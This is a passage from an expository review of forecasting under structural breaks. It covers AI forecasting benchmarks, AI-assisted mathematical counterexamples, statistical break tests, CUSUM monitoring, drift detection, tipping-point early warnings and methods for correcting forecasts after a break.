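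A second test used 9,024 layered compounds, in which atoms of one element sit between the sheets of a host material. When Sugiura and Mizoguchi withheld entire hosts from training, the typical error rose only from 0.055 to 0.099. Predictions were clearly worse for two hosts. One contained yttrium, which was rare in the training compounds. The other was graphite. Carbon was common in the training data, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host in the collection, and its electrons spread across whole sheets.

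The two kinds of extrapolation correspond to a trend that continues and one that breaks. Extending 100 + 2t to period 60 gives values higher than any in the data, but the forecasts are good if the rule still holds. If the slope changes in period 51, even the next few forecasts will be wrong. A chemist has one advantage over a forecaster, because graphite's structure is known before anyone tests a graphite compound. But Sugiura and Mizoguchi explained their two failures after finding them. Predicting which hosts a model will fail on would be a harder and more useful test. Sugiura and Mizoguchi recommend adding some examples of the unfamiliar kind to the training data, which turns a discontinuous problem into a continuous one, but a forecaster has no such examples until after the trend breaks.

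### Predicting scientific advances

Language models can rank both compounds and research ideas. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, from 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned these into 17,429 questions of four kinds and put them to six models. The table covers only advances that appeared after each model's training cutoff.

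| Question | Range across the six models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will succeed? | 43% to 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 45% to 53% correct | 50% by guessing |
| When will it appear? | Typically 4 to 26 months too late | |
| How could someone achieve it? | 3.3 to 5.0 out of 10 | |

One question was about finding a way to strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without further affecting their breathing. GPT-5.4, the best model at choosing approaches, predicted that no method would be shown to do this by December 2025 and gave November 2029 as the likely date. The result appeared in December 2025.

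Of these tasks, choosing among four approaches is the most like prospecting, and the models did it well. Their failures on the other questions are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 49% on yes-or-no questions about advances after its cutoff, but it scored only 50% on questions about earlier advances, even though its training data could have included those papers. So these questions may test knowledge of fine detail more than foresight. Many are as specific as the question about a body in a Detroit trash can, and "no" is usually a sensible answer to a question that narrow.

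The choice of events also makes the predicted dates look too late. Every advance in CUSP had happened by March 2026. If an advance is equally likely to arrive in 2025, 2027 or 2029, a reasonable forecast is 2027. But only the advances that arrived in 2025 could enter the test, and for those the forecast is two years late. This can't explain every late date. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues also asked when AI agents would reach 83% on a computer-use benchmark. All the models gave dates later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score.

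People given the same background information did better than GPT-4o, scoring 73% against 52.5% on yes-or-no questions and 67% against 40% on approaches. The people answered after many of the events had happened, so some may have heard the results. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

### Picking ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided hindsight by testing predictions of outcomes that nobody yet knew. They used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 summarized each project anonymously in about 500 words, leaving out the money raised so far. About 20 language models then compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons per model. A group of 346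 managers split the same comparisons among them, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured by own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
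| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and Gemini's score probably includes some luck, since it was the best of many models. But several other models also exceeded 0.60. The leading models were also among the best on a second set of 26 projects, though their correlations were lower.

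The last column of the table shows that a poor overall ranking can still pick out projects that raise a lot of money. The managers were barely better than chance at ordering pairs, yet their five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the largest alone accounted for about 41% of the top five's money. Anyone who left it out lost most of that share, however well they ordered the rest. The best investor apparently made mistakes near the top, where each mistake lost more money, while the managers made theirs mostly among projects that raised little. On this measure the managers did about as well as the models, although Csaszar and colleagues stress that the best models captured far more of the value than the best individual.

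### Reasoning against the data

Kickstarter projects are new, but their backers' tastes are much the same as before. Felin and Sako, in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, argue that the most important decisions are different. Airbnb's founders proposed that travellers would sleep in strangers' homes. Investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea, and no data supported it. The founders reasoned that strangers would trust one another if a website let them rate each other, and they ran experiments that produced the missing data. Felin and Sako call this "counter-to-data" reasoning and hold that AI cannot do it, because AI learns from the past and cannot produce anything far beyond its training data.

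Some of their evidence comes from simple puzzles that language models failed in 2024, but newer models have made it out of date. They also cite more relevant research on venture capital firms that use machine learning, which found that these firms favour start-ups resembling earlier ones, and that such start-ups are less likely to become major successes. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, raises a similar concern about systems that recommend research topics. These systems learn from published work, which leaves out the ideas that scientists considered and dropped. A system that accurately predicts what scientists will study next may recommend only what they would have done anyway. Khosrowi notes, however, that one system was designed to look for promising hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to think of.

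The venture tournament is evidence against the claim that people judge new businesses better than AI does. It doesn't test whether AI could have thought of Airbnb, and Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task may be unusually well suited to learning from past patterns. CUSP's results seem to support Felin and Sako, but its yes-or-no questions are too doubtful a measure to settle the disagreement.

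AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 are a more direct test. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that the maximum grows barely faster than n, according to the newsletter Natural 20. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The training data would have favoured the opposite conclusion, so the strong form of Felin and Sako's claim is false.

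In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a second discovery, a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program and report that a person, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. The AI supplied no theory to explain its answer. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, could explain which terms appear in the map but not the numbers in front of them.

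A language model that answers from its training data can still repeat an outdated consensus. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude did not have the news and replied that nobody had found a counterexample, even though the same family of models had helped to overturn belief in the conjecture.

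The difference is probably that mathematical ideas are easy to test. In the model of prioritized search, the fewer resources a test takes, the smaller the chance of success that justifies it. A computer can check a proposed counterexample in moments, so an AI system can try many unlikely ideas. Testing Airbnb meant building a website and finding hosts. Felin and Sako say that experiments in the world cannot be automated, but Agrawal and colleagues describe laboratories in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it and the result improves the next proposal. Somebody still has to decide what these laboratories should look for. In a later paper, *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), the same economists assume, but do not show, that human judgement is indispensable where data are sparse.

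The Airbnb example is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an idea has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times its cost, there is good reason to try it even when a model correctly predicts that it will probably fail. The founders needed to go against the data only if it greatly understated their chances. People seldom write about founders who ignored the evidence and failed, so a famous success cannot show how often such reasoning works.

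### Listing possible futures

Foresight, the second sense of prospecting, deals with possible futures rather than compounds or companies. It lists breaks that could happen without saying when. A list made in 1983, for example, could have included British banks starting to pay interest on current accounts. An economist could then have worked out how much this would cut the cost of keeping money in an account. The list would not have predicted the change in 1984, but the economist could have had a corrected model of the demand for money ready for it.

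The list shouldn't include every imaginable change. Futuribles requires people who propose a radical change to show that it is possible, and to consider how changes would affect one another. A list can guide decisions even without probabilities. A hospital preparing for a new influenza strain, a measles outbreak and a drug-resistant fungus may find that isolation rooms would help with all three, while a stock of influenza drugs would help with only the first.

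Governments and researchers already use AI for parts of this work. *From Prediction to Foresight* describes simulations of the possible effects of policies and a United Nations project in Uganda that analysed radio broadcasts to learn what worried people. It also cites a study in which people forecast 23% more accurately with a language model's help. A language model can also draft dozens of scenarios quickly, but Khosrowi's concern about filtered data probably applies to those scenarios, because written history describes crises that happened in far more detail than those that were narrowly avoided.

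Nobody has a good way to score the results. A scenario without a date or a probability can't receive a Brier score, and it is never clearly wrong, because the event could still happen. Counting the breaks on a list would reward long lists, since a list of every possibility would never miss. Foresight can also change what happens. If a government reads about a possible bank run and strengthens its banks, the run may never happen, and the warning will look mistaken. *From Prediction to Foresight* points out the opposite risk, a self-fulfilling prediction.

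Wu and colleagues say that CUSP measures how well AI forecasts particular events, but not how well it can foresee the development of whole fields. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that where outcomes are rare and slow to arrive, researchers could test strategic foresight in detailed simulations of markets, much as engineers use simulations to train robots. But a simulation can produce only the kinds of break that its designers built in or that follow from its rules, so it is a poor test of whether anyone can think of other kinds. A fairer test would be to ask two groups for equally long lists of possible breaks, seal the lists, and later compare how many real breaks each had included. If major breaks happened roughly once a decade, thirty years would give only three cases.

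## Can a break be foreseen or detected early?

Detecting a break that has already begun is easier than predicting when one will begin, because a break changes the data. At first, though, those changes look like ordinary noise. Predicting the date usually takes information that the series doesn't contain.

### Testing past data for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a date known in advance, such as the start of a war. Take the example series, which rises by 2 each period until period 50 and then falls by 1. Suppose the modeller now has 60 readings and suspects a break after period 50. The test has three steps:

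1. Fit one line to all 60 readings and add up the squared errors. This total, SSR₀, is about 3,400.
2. Fit one line to the first 50 readings and another to the last ten, and add up the squared errors from both. This total, SSR₁, is about 1,400.
3. Calculate F = [(SSR₀ − SSR₁)/q] / [SSR₁/(T − 2q)], where q is the number of coefficients in each line (2) and T is the number of readings (60).

The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the ordinary noise. Here F is (2,000/2) / (1,400/56), which is 40. If the rule had not changed, F would exceed 3.2 only 5% of the time. With only four readings after the break, F would typically be about 5, and noise could by chance bring it below 3.2. The test also assumes that the noise is equally large before and after the date, so a break in variance can distort the result.

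The break date for an ordinary F test has to be chosen without looking at the data. A modeller who tests the date that looks most suspicious on a graph will find too many breaks, because the largest of many F values is often high by chance. The SupF test allows for this by calculating F at every candidate date and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold. For a simple shift in the average, the threshold rises from about 4 to nearly 9. *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025) used this test on cryptocurrency data from around the 2024 US election.

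The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. The modeller first sets a minimum length for each segment between breaks, often 15% of the data. A computer fits a rule to every allowed segment and records the squared error. It then finds the dates that give the smallest total error for one break, two breaks and so on. The best way to split a series with five breaks contains the best way to split a shorter stretch of it with four, so the computer can reuse earlier results instead of trying every combination. With 60 readings and no minimum length, there are about 5 million ways to place five breaks but only 1,830 segments to fit. The modeller keeps an extra break only if it reduces the error by more than chance would.

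*Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) applied the method to the changing importance of each input in a set of forecasting models. The most common break date was September 2021, when the energy crisis began. A different test confirmed a significant change in 76% of those cases, though not always at the same date.

These methods are more useful for studying a series' past than for forecasting its next value. If each segment must contain at least 15% of the observations, the Bai-Perron method could not date the break in the example until about nine periods after it, when the old trend line is already off by 27.

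### Monitoring a series with CUSUM

A CUSUM chart, which engineers first used for quality control in factories, tracks a running total of a model's errors. (The name is short for "cumulative sum".) In each period the modeller divides the error by the usual standard deviation, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, the modeller resets it to zero:

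S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + e(t) − 0.5)

Here e(t) is the forecast minus the outcome, in standard deviations, and 0.5 is the allowance. While the old rule holds, errors average zero, so subtracting the allowance at each step tends to bring the total back down. A second total, with the sign of e(t) reversed, detects outcomes that are higher than forecast.

In the example, the standard deviation is 5 and the old line's average error grows by 3 each period, or 0.6 standard deviations. The table leaves out the noise.

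| Periods after the break | Forecast off by | Error in standard deviations | Error minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds in the fifth period, when the forecast is off by 15. Noise usually shifts the alarm by at most one period.

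The running total helps most with small shifts. If the average moves permanently by one standard deviation, a rule that raises an alarm only when a single error exceeds three standard deviations takes about 44 periods on average to do so, while CUSUM takes about ten. But an outlier can make CUSUM raise a false alarm, since one error of six standard deviations adds 5.5 to the total, which is enough to trigger it at once. In their paper on breaks in trend, Castle and colleagues look for a more specific pattern, a run of next-period errors that have the same sign and keep growing. An outlier produces only one large error, and a level shift makes a fixed line miss by about the same amount each time.

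### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The next table shows the effect for three thresholds, assuming independent, normally distributed errors and a chart that detects both upward and downward shifts.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a lasting shift of one standard deviation | Alarm in the example | Forecast off by |
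|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 60 periods | 6 periods | 4th period | 12 |
| 5 | About 470 periods | 10 periods | 5th period | 15 |
| 8 | Over 9,000 periods | 16 periods | 6th period | 18 |

In the example, a high threshold delays detection only slightly, because the error grows so fast that the total soon passes any threshold. For a small, constant shift, raising the threshold from 3 to 8 delays detection by ten more periods.

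The right threshold also depends on how many series are being monitored. A retailer with one monthly sales series might accept a false alarm every five years, which is the average rate at a threshold of 3. If it monitored 1,000 shops at the same threshold, it would get about 17 false alarms a month, and its staff might start to ignore them. A threshold of 5 would cut that to about two. Real forecast errors tend to persist from one period to the next, which produces more false alarms than the table shows.

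Late outcomes delay detection further, whatever the threshold. If each outcome arrives four periods late, an alarm that would have come in the fifth period, when the forecast was off by 15, comes in the ninth, when it is off by 27. Most methods for detecting such changes assume that outcomes arrive with the inputs, but *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) calls this rare in practice. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

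*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delays in receiving outcomes affect the detection of falling performance in a simulated mental-health classifier handling 300 cases a day. A detector was set to raise an alarm when precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5%. With immediate outcomes, the alarm came soon after precision began to fall. A one-week delay in outcomes postponed the alarm by about a week. With realistic delays of months or years, the simulation ended before any alarm came.

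### Detecting a shift without outcomes

A modeller can compare recent inputs with the training data without waiting for outcomes. Suppose 30% of the patients in a model's training sample were under 40, compared with 45% of recent patients. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, uses the largest such gap across all age cutoffs. With 500 patients in each sample, a largest gap of more than 8.6 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the 15-point gap counts as a shift. With 50 patients in each, the threshold is 27 points, so the same gap could be chance.

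Pictures and long records have too many inputs to test each one separately for change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared alternatives by altering several datasets in known ways. The best method used a pretrained classifier to reduce each case to a few numbers, then tested whether those numbers differed between old and new cases. Training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones was more useful for showing what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

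Later work has focused on making such checks practical. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express adapted statistical process control, the family of factory methods that includes CUSUM, to very large datasets without outcomes. They found that their method detected more real shifts than earlier methods when computing time was limited.

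No improvement of this kind can reveal a pure concept shift, such as the one between the spam filter's old users and a new user who wanted newsletters. If P(X) hasn't changed, old and new inputs come from the same distribution, so a test that uses only the inputs will raise alarms at its usual false-alarm rate, however wrong the predictions have become. A 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), confirmed that such detectors miss a concept shift unless the inputs shift too.

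*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that fraudsters can cause this kind of concept shift deliberately, by changing their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to honest ones. A bank that monitors only its model's inputs could therefore miss the most costly change.

Input tests also flag harmless changes. With a million patients in each sample, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, though it would hardly affect any prediction. In the mental-health simulation, monitors checked 22 inputs at each step and occasionally raised alarms before anything had changed. These alarms were unrelated to the size of the real shift, and the monitors gave no reliable signal while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

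An organisation that can get a few outcomes early should probably concentrate on doing so. A bank could phone a random sample of the customers whose payments its model flagged as fraud. It would need to check about 220 flagged payments to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 0.78 to 0.70. It would also have to check some payments the model had passed, because precision doesn't measure how much fraud the model misses.

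### The ADIA Lab challenge

Contests show how well the best current methods detect breaks when the right answer is known. In 2025 ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ran one with CrunchDAO, a company that hosts such contests. According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge*, each entrant got 10,000 artificial series to learn from, most with 1,000 to 5,000 values. Each series had a marked date, and entrants had to score how likely it was that the rule generating the series had changed then. The breaks included changes in the average, the variance, the shape of the distribution and the dependence of each value on earlier ones.

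CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge* reports AUCs from 89.85% down to 86.72% for the entries in second to tenth place. These scores are good but far from perfect, even though the entrants knew the date of any possible break and usually had hundreds of readings or more to compare.

Inni Dynamics' *Structural Break Detection* describes the seventh-placed entry, which scored 88.34%. Its author calculated many statistics for the data before and after the date, including the results of classical tests, and trained a model made of decision trees on them. The most important input, with about 23% of the total weight, was the spread of the whole series, which doesn't directly compare the two sides of the date. It might reflect the breaks themselves, since a jump increases the overall spread, or how the organisers generated the series.

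A trained detector is itself a predictive model, so it can fail on series unlike those it learned from. Another participant's *Performance Summary* compared 25 detectors on two datasets, and the best two on the first dataset came sixth and tenth on the second. The participant's *Detailed Analysis* reports that one fell from an AUC of 0.793 to 0.653, while a model with tighter limits on its complexity rose from 0.742 to 0.771. Several detectors were right about 70% of the time by predicting "no break" for every series, which is a good reason to score detectors by AUC instead of accuracy.

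Chow's test addresses the problem of judging a marked date. The 2026 contest was closer to monitoring with CUSUM. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab x Crunch* (2026) explains that entrants received new readings one at a time and had to give a score after each, without knowing when a break would come. Half of the series had no break. This is much closer to a forecaster's position than judging a marked date is, so the 2025 scores probably overstate how quickly the same methods would notice a break in practice.

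### Early warnings before a tipping point

Some breaks might be detectable in advance. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system into a very different state that is hard to reverse, as when a lake switches from clear to murky water. As a system approaches certain tipping points, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down.

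The earlier model of a series that returns to its average shows what to look for. When r, the share of a gap that remains one period later, is 0.8, half of a gap disappears in about three periods. When r is 0.95, this takes between 13 and 14. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the series itself rises from about 1.7 to 3.2. Each reading also becomes more similar to the one before. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the relation as

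r = e^(−αΔ)

where Δ is the time between readings and α is the strength of the pull back to the average. The tipping point comes when α reaches zero and r reaches 1. A researcher can estimate r in successive stretches of data and extend its trend towards 1 to predict roughly when the system will tip.

Detecting a rise in r requires a lot of data. With 50 readings, an estimate of r near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 between two stretches of that length could easily be chance. Forecasting a break by extending the trend in r also assumes that whatever is weakening the system will continue at a similar pace.

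Early warning signals have had some success. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* mentions that they have been tested in several model systems and used to predict failures in electrical grids. But *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites a study that found them of limited use on real lake data.

Du Plessis and colleagues explain why some breaks give no signal. Critical slowing down occurs when conditions change slowly and the current state gradually loses its stability. A large random shock, such as a storm hitting a lake, can instead push a system out of a state that is still stable. Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up, so that it tips without reaching the usual threshold. There would also be no reason to expect slower recovery in the British demand for money before 1984, because a new law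 caused that break.

False alarms are just as much of a problem, and studies of past collapses tend to hide them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lakes will tip in the next decade, and that the signal appears in 80% of those 20 and, by chance, in 20% of the other 980. A researcher who studies only lakes that tipped will find the signal in 80% of them and think it very reliable. But the signal will appear in 16 lakes that tip and 196 that don't, so a lake with the signal has only about a 7.5% chance of tipping. Mistaking the 80% for the 7.5% is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work on how this fallacy affects research on early warnings.

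A 7.5% chance is still nearly four times the average lake's 2%, and may justify action. If losing the lake would cost $10 million, the rule for the hospital's extra ward implies that a measure certain to save it is worth paying up to $750,000 for. Du Plessis and colleagues note that nobody would need a warning to adopt a measure that cost nothing. They also argue that a warning must come with a deadline, because otherwise nobody can judge whether it was right.

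### Early warnings from deep learning

In 2021 Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise approaching tipping points. Real collapses are too rare to train on, so they simulated many series heading for tipping points of several mathematical types. The network learned combinations of features beyond rising variance and slower recovery. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, it did well on simulated data and some real records.

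Other researchers have also trained networks on simulations. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that their network reliably predicted real transitions, from rapid climate change to the collapse of animal populations. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, went further and predicted when a system would tip, even from readings taken at irregular intervals.

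These networks work only to the extent that real systems behave like the simulated ones near a tipping point. Many probably do, because very different systems follow similar mathematics there. But a network can't find a signal in data that contain none, and *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023), a follow-up by Bury's group, cites work showing that ecological shifts can come without warning. Because collapses are rare, most alarms would be false even from a much better network. If 2% of lakes will tip, and a network catches 90% of those and gives false alarms for 5% of the others, a lake with an alarm has a 27% chance of tipping.

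A warning signal that detects one financial crisis can fail in another. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) set the threshold for its crisis indicator on data from 2003 to 2006 and tested it on 2007 to 2010. The indicator flagged every crisis period, though only 28% of its alarms were right, and its AUC was 0.818. For the COVID-19 crash the AUC was 0.009, so the indicator ranked nearly every calm period as more dangerous than the crisis periods. For 2022 it was 0.515, about the same as guessing. The indicator apparently responded to a slow build-up of stress across markets, and the pandemic had no such build-up.

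### What it would take to forecast a break

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break and illustrate them with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2007–09 financial crisis.

| Condition | Tsunami | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The break has causes that come before it | Yes, an undersea earthquake | Partly. Risky lending came first, but the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers also depended on a policy decision |
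| Relevant information exists | Not for the earthquake, but sensors can detect a tsunami once it starts | Some |
| The forecaster has it in time | No, because only the Pacific had such sensors | Partly. Large loans kept off banks' balance sheets came to light later |
| The model uses it | Possible, from the wave's location, speed and force | Always difficult in economics |
| There is a way to choose the right model | Yes, physical theory | Economists disagree about how |
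| The forecast is accurate enough, with a reliable margin of error | Yes, for when and where the wave will arrive | No, the margins are very wide and their reliability is unknown |

Whether a break is predictable depends on who is forecasting and when. Nobody had the measurements needed to forecast the earthquake that caused the tsunami, and forecasters could have predicted the tsunami itself only for places the wave had not yet reached. Castle and colleagues give the example of James Cook's arrival in New Zealand in 1769. A Maori watcher on the shore could not have predicted it, but an observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have followed the ship for weeks.

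The information needed to foresee an economic break often lies outside economics. Castle and colleagues distinguish the regular influences on a series, such as prices and incomes, from the events that shift them, such as new laws, wars and inventions. A model of the demand for money normally includes interest rates but not bills before Parliament. Adding another economic variable doesn't necessarily help, because if a jump in that variable causes the jump in the series being forecast, the forecaster must still see the first jump early enough or forecast it too.

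AI systems that read the news help with the third condition and perhaps the fourth. But a forecaster who reads about a new law must still estimate how much it will change people's behaviour, often without a similar case to learn from.

Success can also be hard to recognise, as when a warning of a bank run prevents it. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the brakes repaired, soon afterwards avoids a crash by stopping suddenly, and doesn't complain to the garage that no crash happened.

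Castle and colleagues had no clear economic example of a break that someone had forecast before it began. They therefore recommend instead forecasting the course of a break once it is under way and keeping a method ready that recovers quickly after a failure.

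## What keeps a model useful after a break?

Just after a break, a forecaster has plenty of data from before it and very little from after. Using the old data makes forecasts wrong on average, and relying on the few new data points makes them noisy. Most fixes reduce one of these problems but worsen the other, so whether a fix helps depends on the size of the break and how long ago it happened.

### How much old data to keep

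Suppose the average of a series has shifted by d, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A forecaster estimates the new average as the plain mean of the v readings since the shift and the last k readings before it. The expected squared error of that estimate is

(dk/(k + v))² + 1/(k + v)

The first term is the squared bias, because old readings make up k/(k + v) of the sample and each is off by d on average. The second term is the noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. The table shows the total when there are four new readings.

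| Old readings kept | Shift of 2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2.61 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 46 | 3.41 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

With four new readings, dropping all the old data is best after a shift of 2 standard deviations of the noise, while keeping four old readings is best after a shift of 0.5. The best share of old readings is about 1/(2vd²), where v is the number of new readings and d is the size of the shift. For a shift of 0.5, that share falls from half to a tenth as the number of new readings rises from four to 20. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, reach the same conclusion for regression models. They add that old data are more useful if the noise increased at the break, because the old readings are then more precise.

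The possible gain from keeping old readings is modest because the next reading has its own noise, with a variance of 1. After a shift of 0.5, keeping four old readings cuts the squared error of the forecast from 1.25 to 1.19, or about 5%. After a shift of 2, keeping them raises the error from 1.25 to 2.13. A forecaster who isn't sure how large the shift was is therefore safer dropping too many old readings than too few.

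Forecasters are usually unsure of a break's size and date, because they have to estimate both from the same few readings. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a small break came after reading 25 of 100, and a standard method dated it to reading 16 on average. Using such estimates to calculate the ideal share of old data generally gave slightly worse forecasts than discarding everything before the estimated break. Dating the break first worked well for large breaks, but for some small ones it was better to skip the dating and average the forecasts from many different starting points in the data. This averaging reduced accuracy by only 2% or 3% when there had been no break.

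### Adding the latest error

Forecasters can also keep the old model and correct its output. If the last forecast was 0.8 too low, they add 0.8 to the next one. Economists call this an intercept correction.

The correction also adds noise to the forecasts, as the earlier series that returned to its average shows. Its long-run average moved from 2 to 6 and r was 0.8, so the old model's next-period forecasts were 0.8 too low after the break. Each error was therefore 0.8 plus that period's noise. Adding the latest error to the next forecast removes the 0.8 but brings in the old noise, which doubles the variance of the forecast error from 1 to 2. Adding the average of the last four errors also removes the 0.8 if all four came after the break, and it adds only a quarter as much variance.

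The table gives mean squared errors when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The figures after the shift assume the series has settled at its new level. For the longer forecasts, the forecaster adds the correction at each of the four steps.

| Forecast | Next period, no shift | Next period, after the shift | Four periods ahead, no shift | Four periods ahead, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
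| Old model | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 7.89 |
| Old model plus latest error | 2.00 | 2.00 | 11.03 | 11.03 |
| Old model plus average of last four errors | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Last value repeated | 1.11 | 1.11 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

The corrected forecasts are equally good with or without the shift. But adding only the latest error makes the forecasts worse, even after a shift of four standard deviations. It would improve the next period's forecast only if the lasting error exceeded one standard deviation of the noise, which here requires a shift of more than five standard deviations.

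After the shift, the baseline that repeats the last value is the best of these forecasts. It doesn't rely on a long-run average, which the shift could make inaccurate, and it suits this series because most of any gap from the average persists from one period to the next. If r were 0.2, the correction based on four errors would do better, with a next-period squared error of 1.25 compared with 1.67 for repeating the last value.

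Forecasting changes instead of levels extends the same idea to series that grow. The forecaster predicts the next period's change and adds it to the last value, so the forecast starts from the series' current level. A change in the growth rate still causes errors, both with this method and when the latest error is added to a forecast as a correction. In the series that rose by 2 each period and then fell by 1, the old line was 30 too high by the tenth period. With the correction, its next-period forecasts would have stayed about 3 too high, because the error grew by 3 each period and the correction was always one period late.

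Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tried these methods on British wages, prices and unemployment. Their model, fitted to data up to 1979, assumed a long-run relation between the three that seems to have changed in the 1980s. Its forecasts of earnings three years ahead were about 9% too high on average. Adding the model's latest error to its forecasts cut this bias to about 3%, but the standard deviation of the errors rose from about 4% to 12%, so the forecasts became less accurate overall. A model of changes alone did best three years ahead. But for forecasts one quarter ahead, the correction reduced the typical error from about 1.7% to 1.2%.

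These methods are also vulnerable to outliers. After a shop loses a month's sales to a strike, a forecaster who repeats the last value will predict another bad month. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2015) therefore examines how such methods cope with one-off shocks and measurement errors as well as level shifts. One compromise keeps the model's structure but replaces its fixed average with a smoothed estimate of the recent level. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, this can beat naive forecasts both one period ahead and further out.

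### Combining forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a trend has broken can average the forecasts of the old model and a corrected one instead of choosing between them. If one forecast is 3 too high and the other is 1 too low, the average is only 1 too high. The COVID-19 and electricity forecasters who did well also combined several models.

A forecaster who combines two forecasts can weight them by their recent results. In a simple scheme, each forecast starts with a weight of 1/2, and the forecaster halves that weight for every unit of squared error. After squared errors of 3 and 1, the weights are 1/16 and 1/4, which rescale to 20% and 80%.

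*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme of this kind to combine a frozen model with two corrected versions of it. One correction came from older data and stayed fixed, and the other followed recent errors. In 28 tests on standard datasets, the combination ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the frozen model to 11.5% more accurate. The paper then applies the scheme to official forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, where it reduced the squared error in every zone. Either correction used alone could make forecasts much worse. In the zone where the official forecast was most accurate, one of them roughly doubled the squared error.

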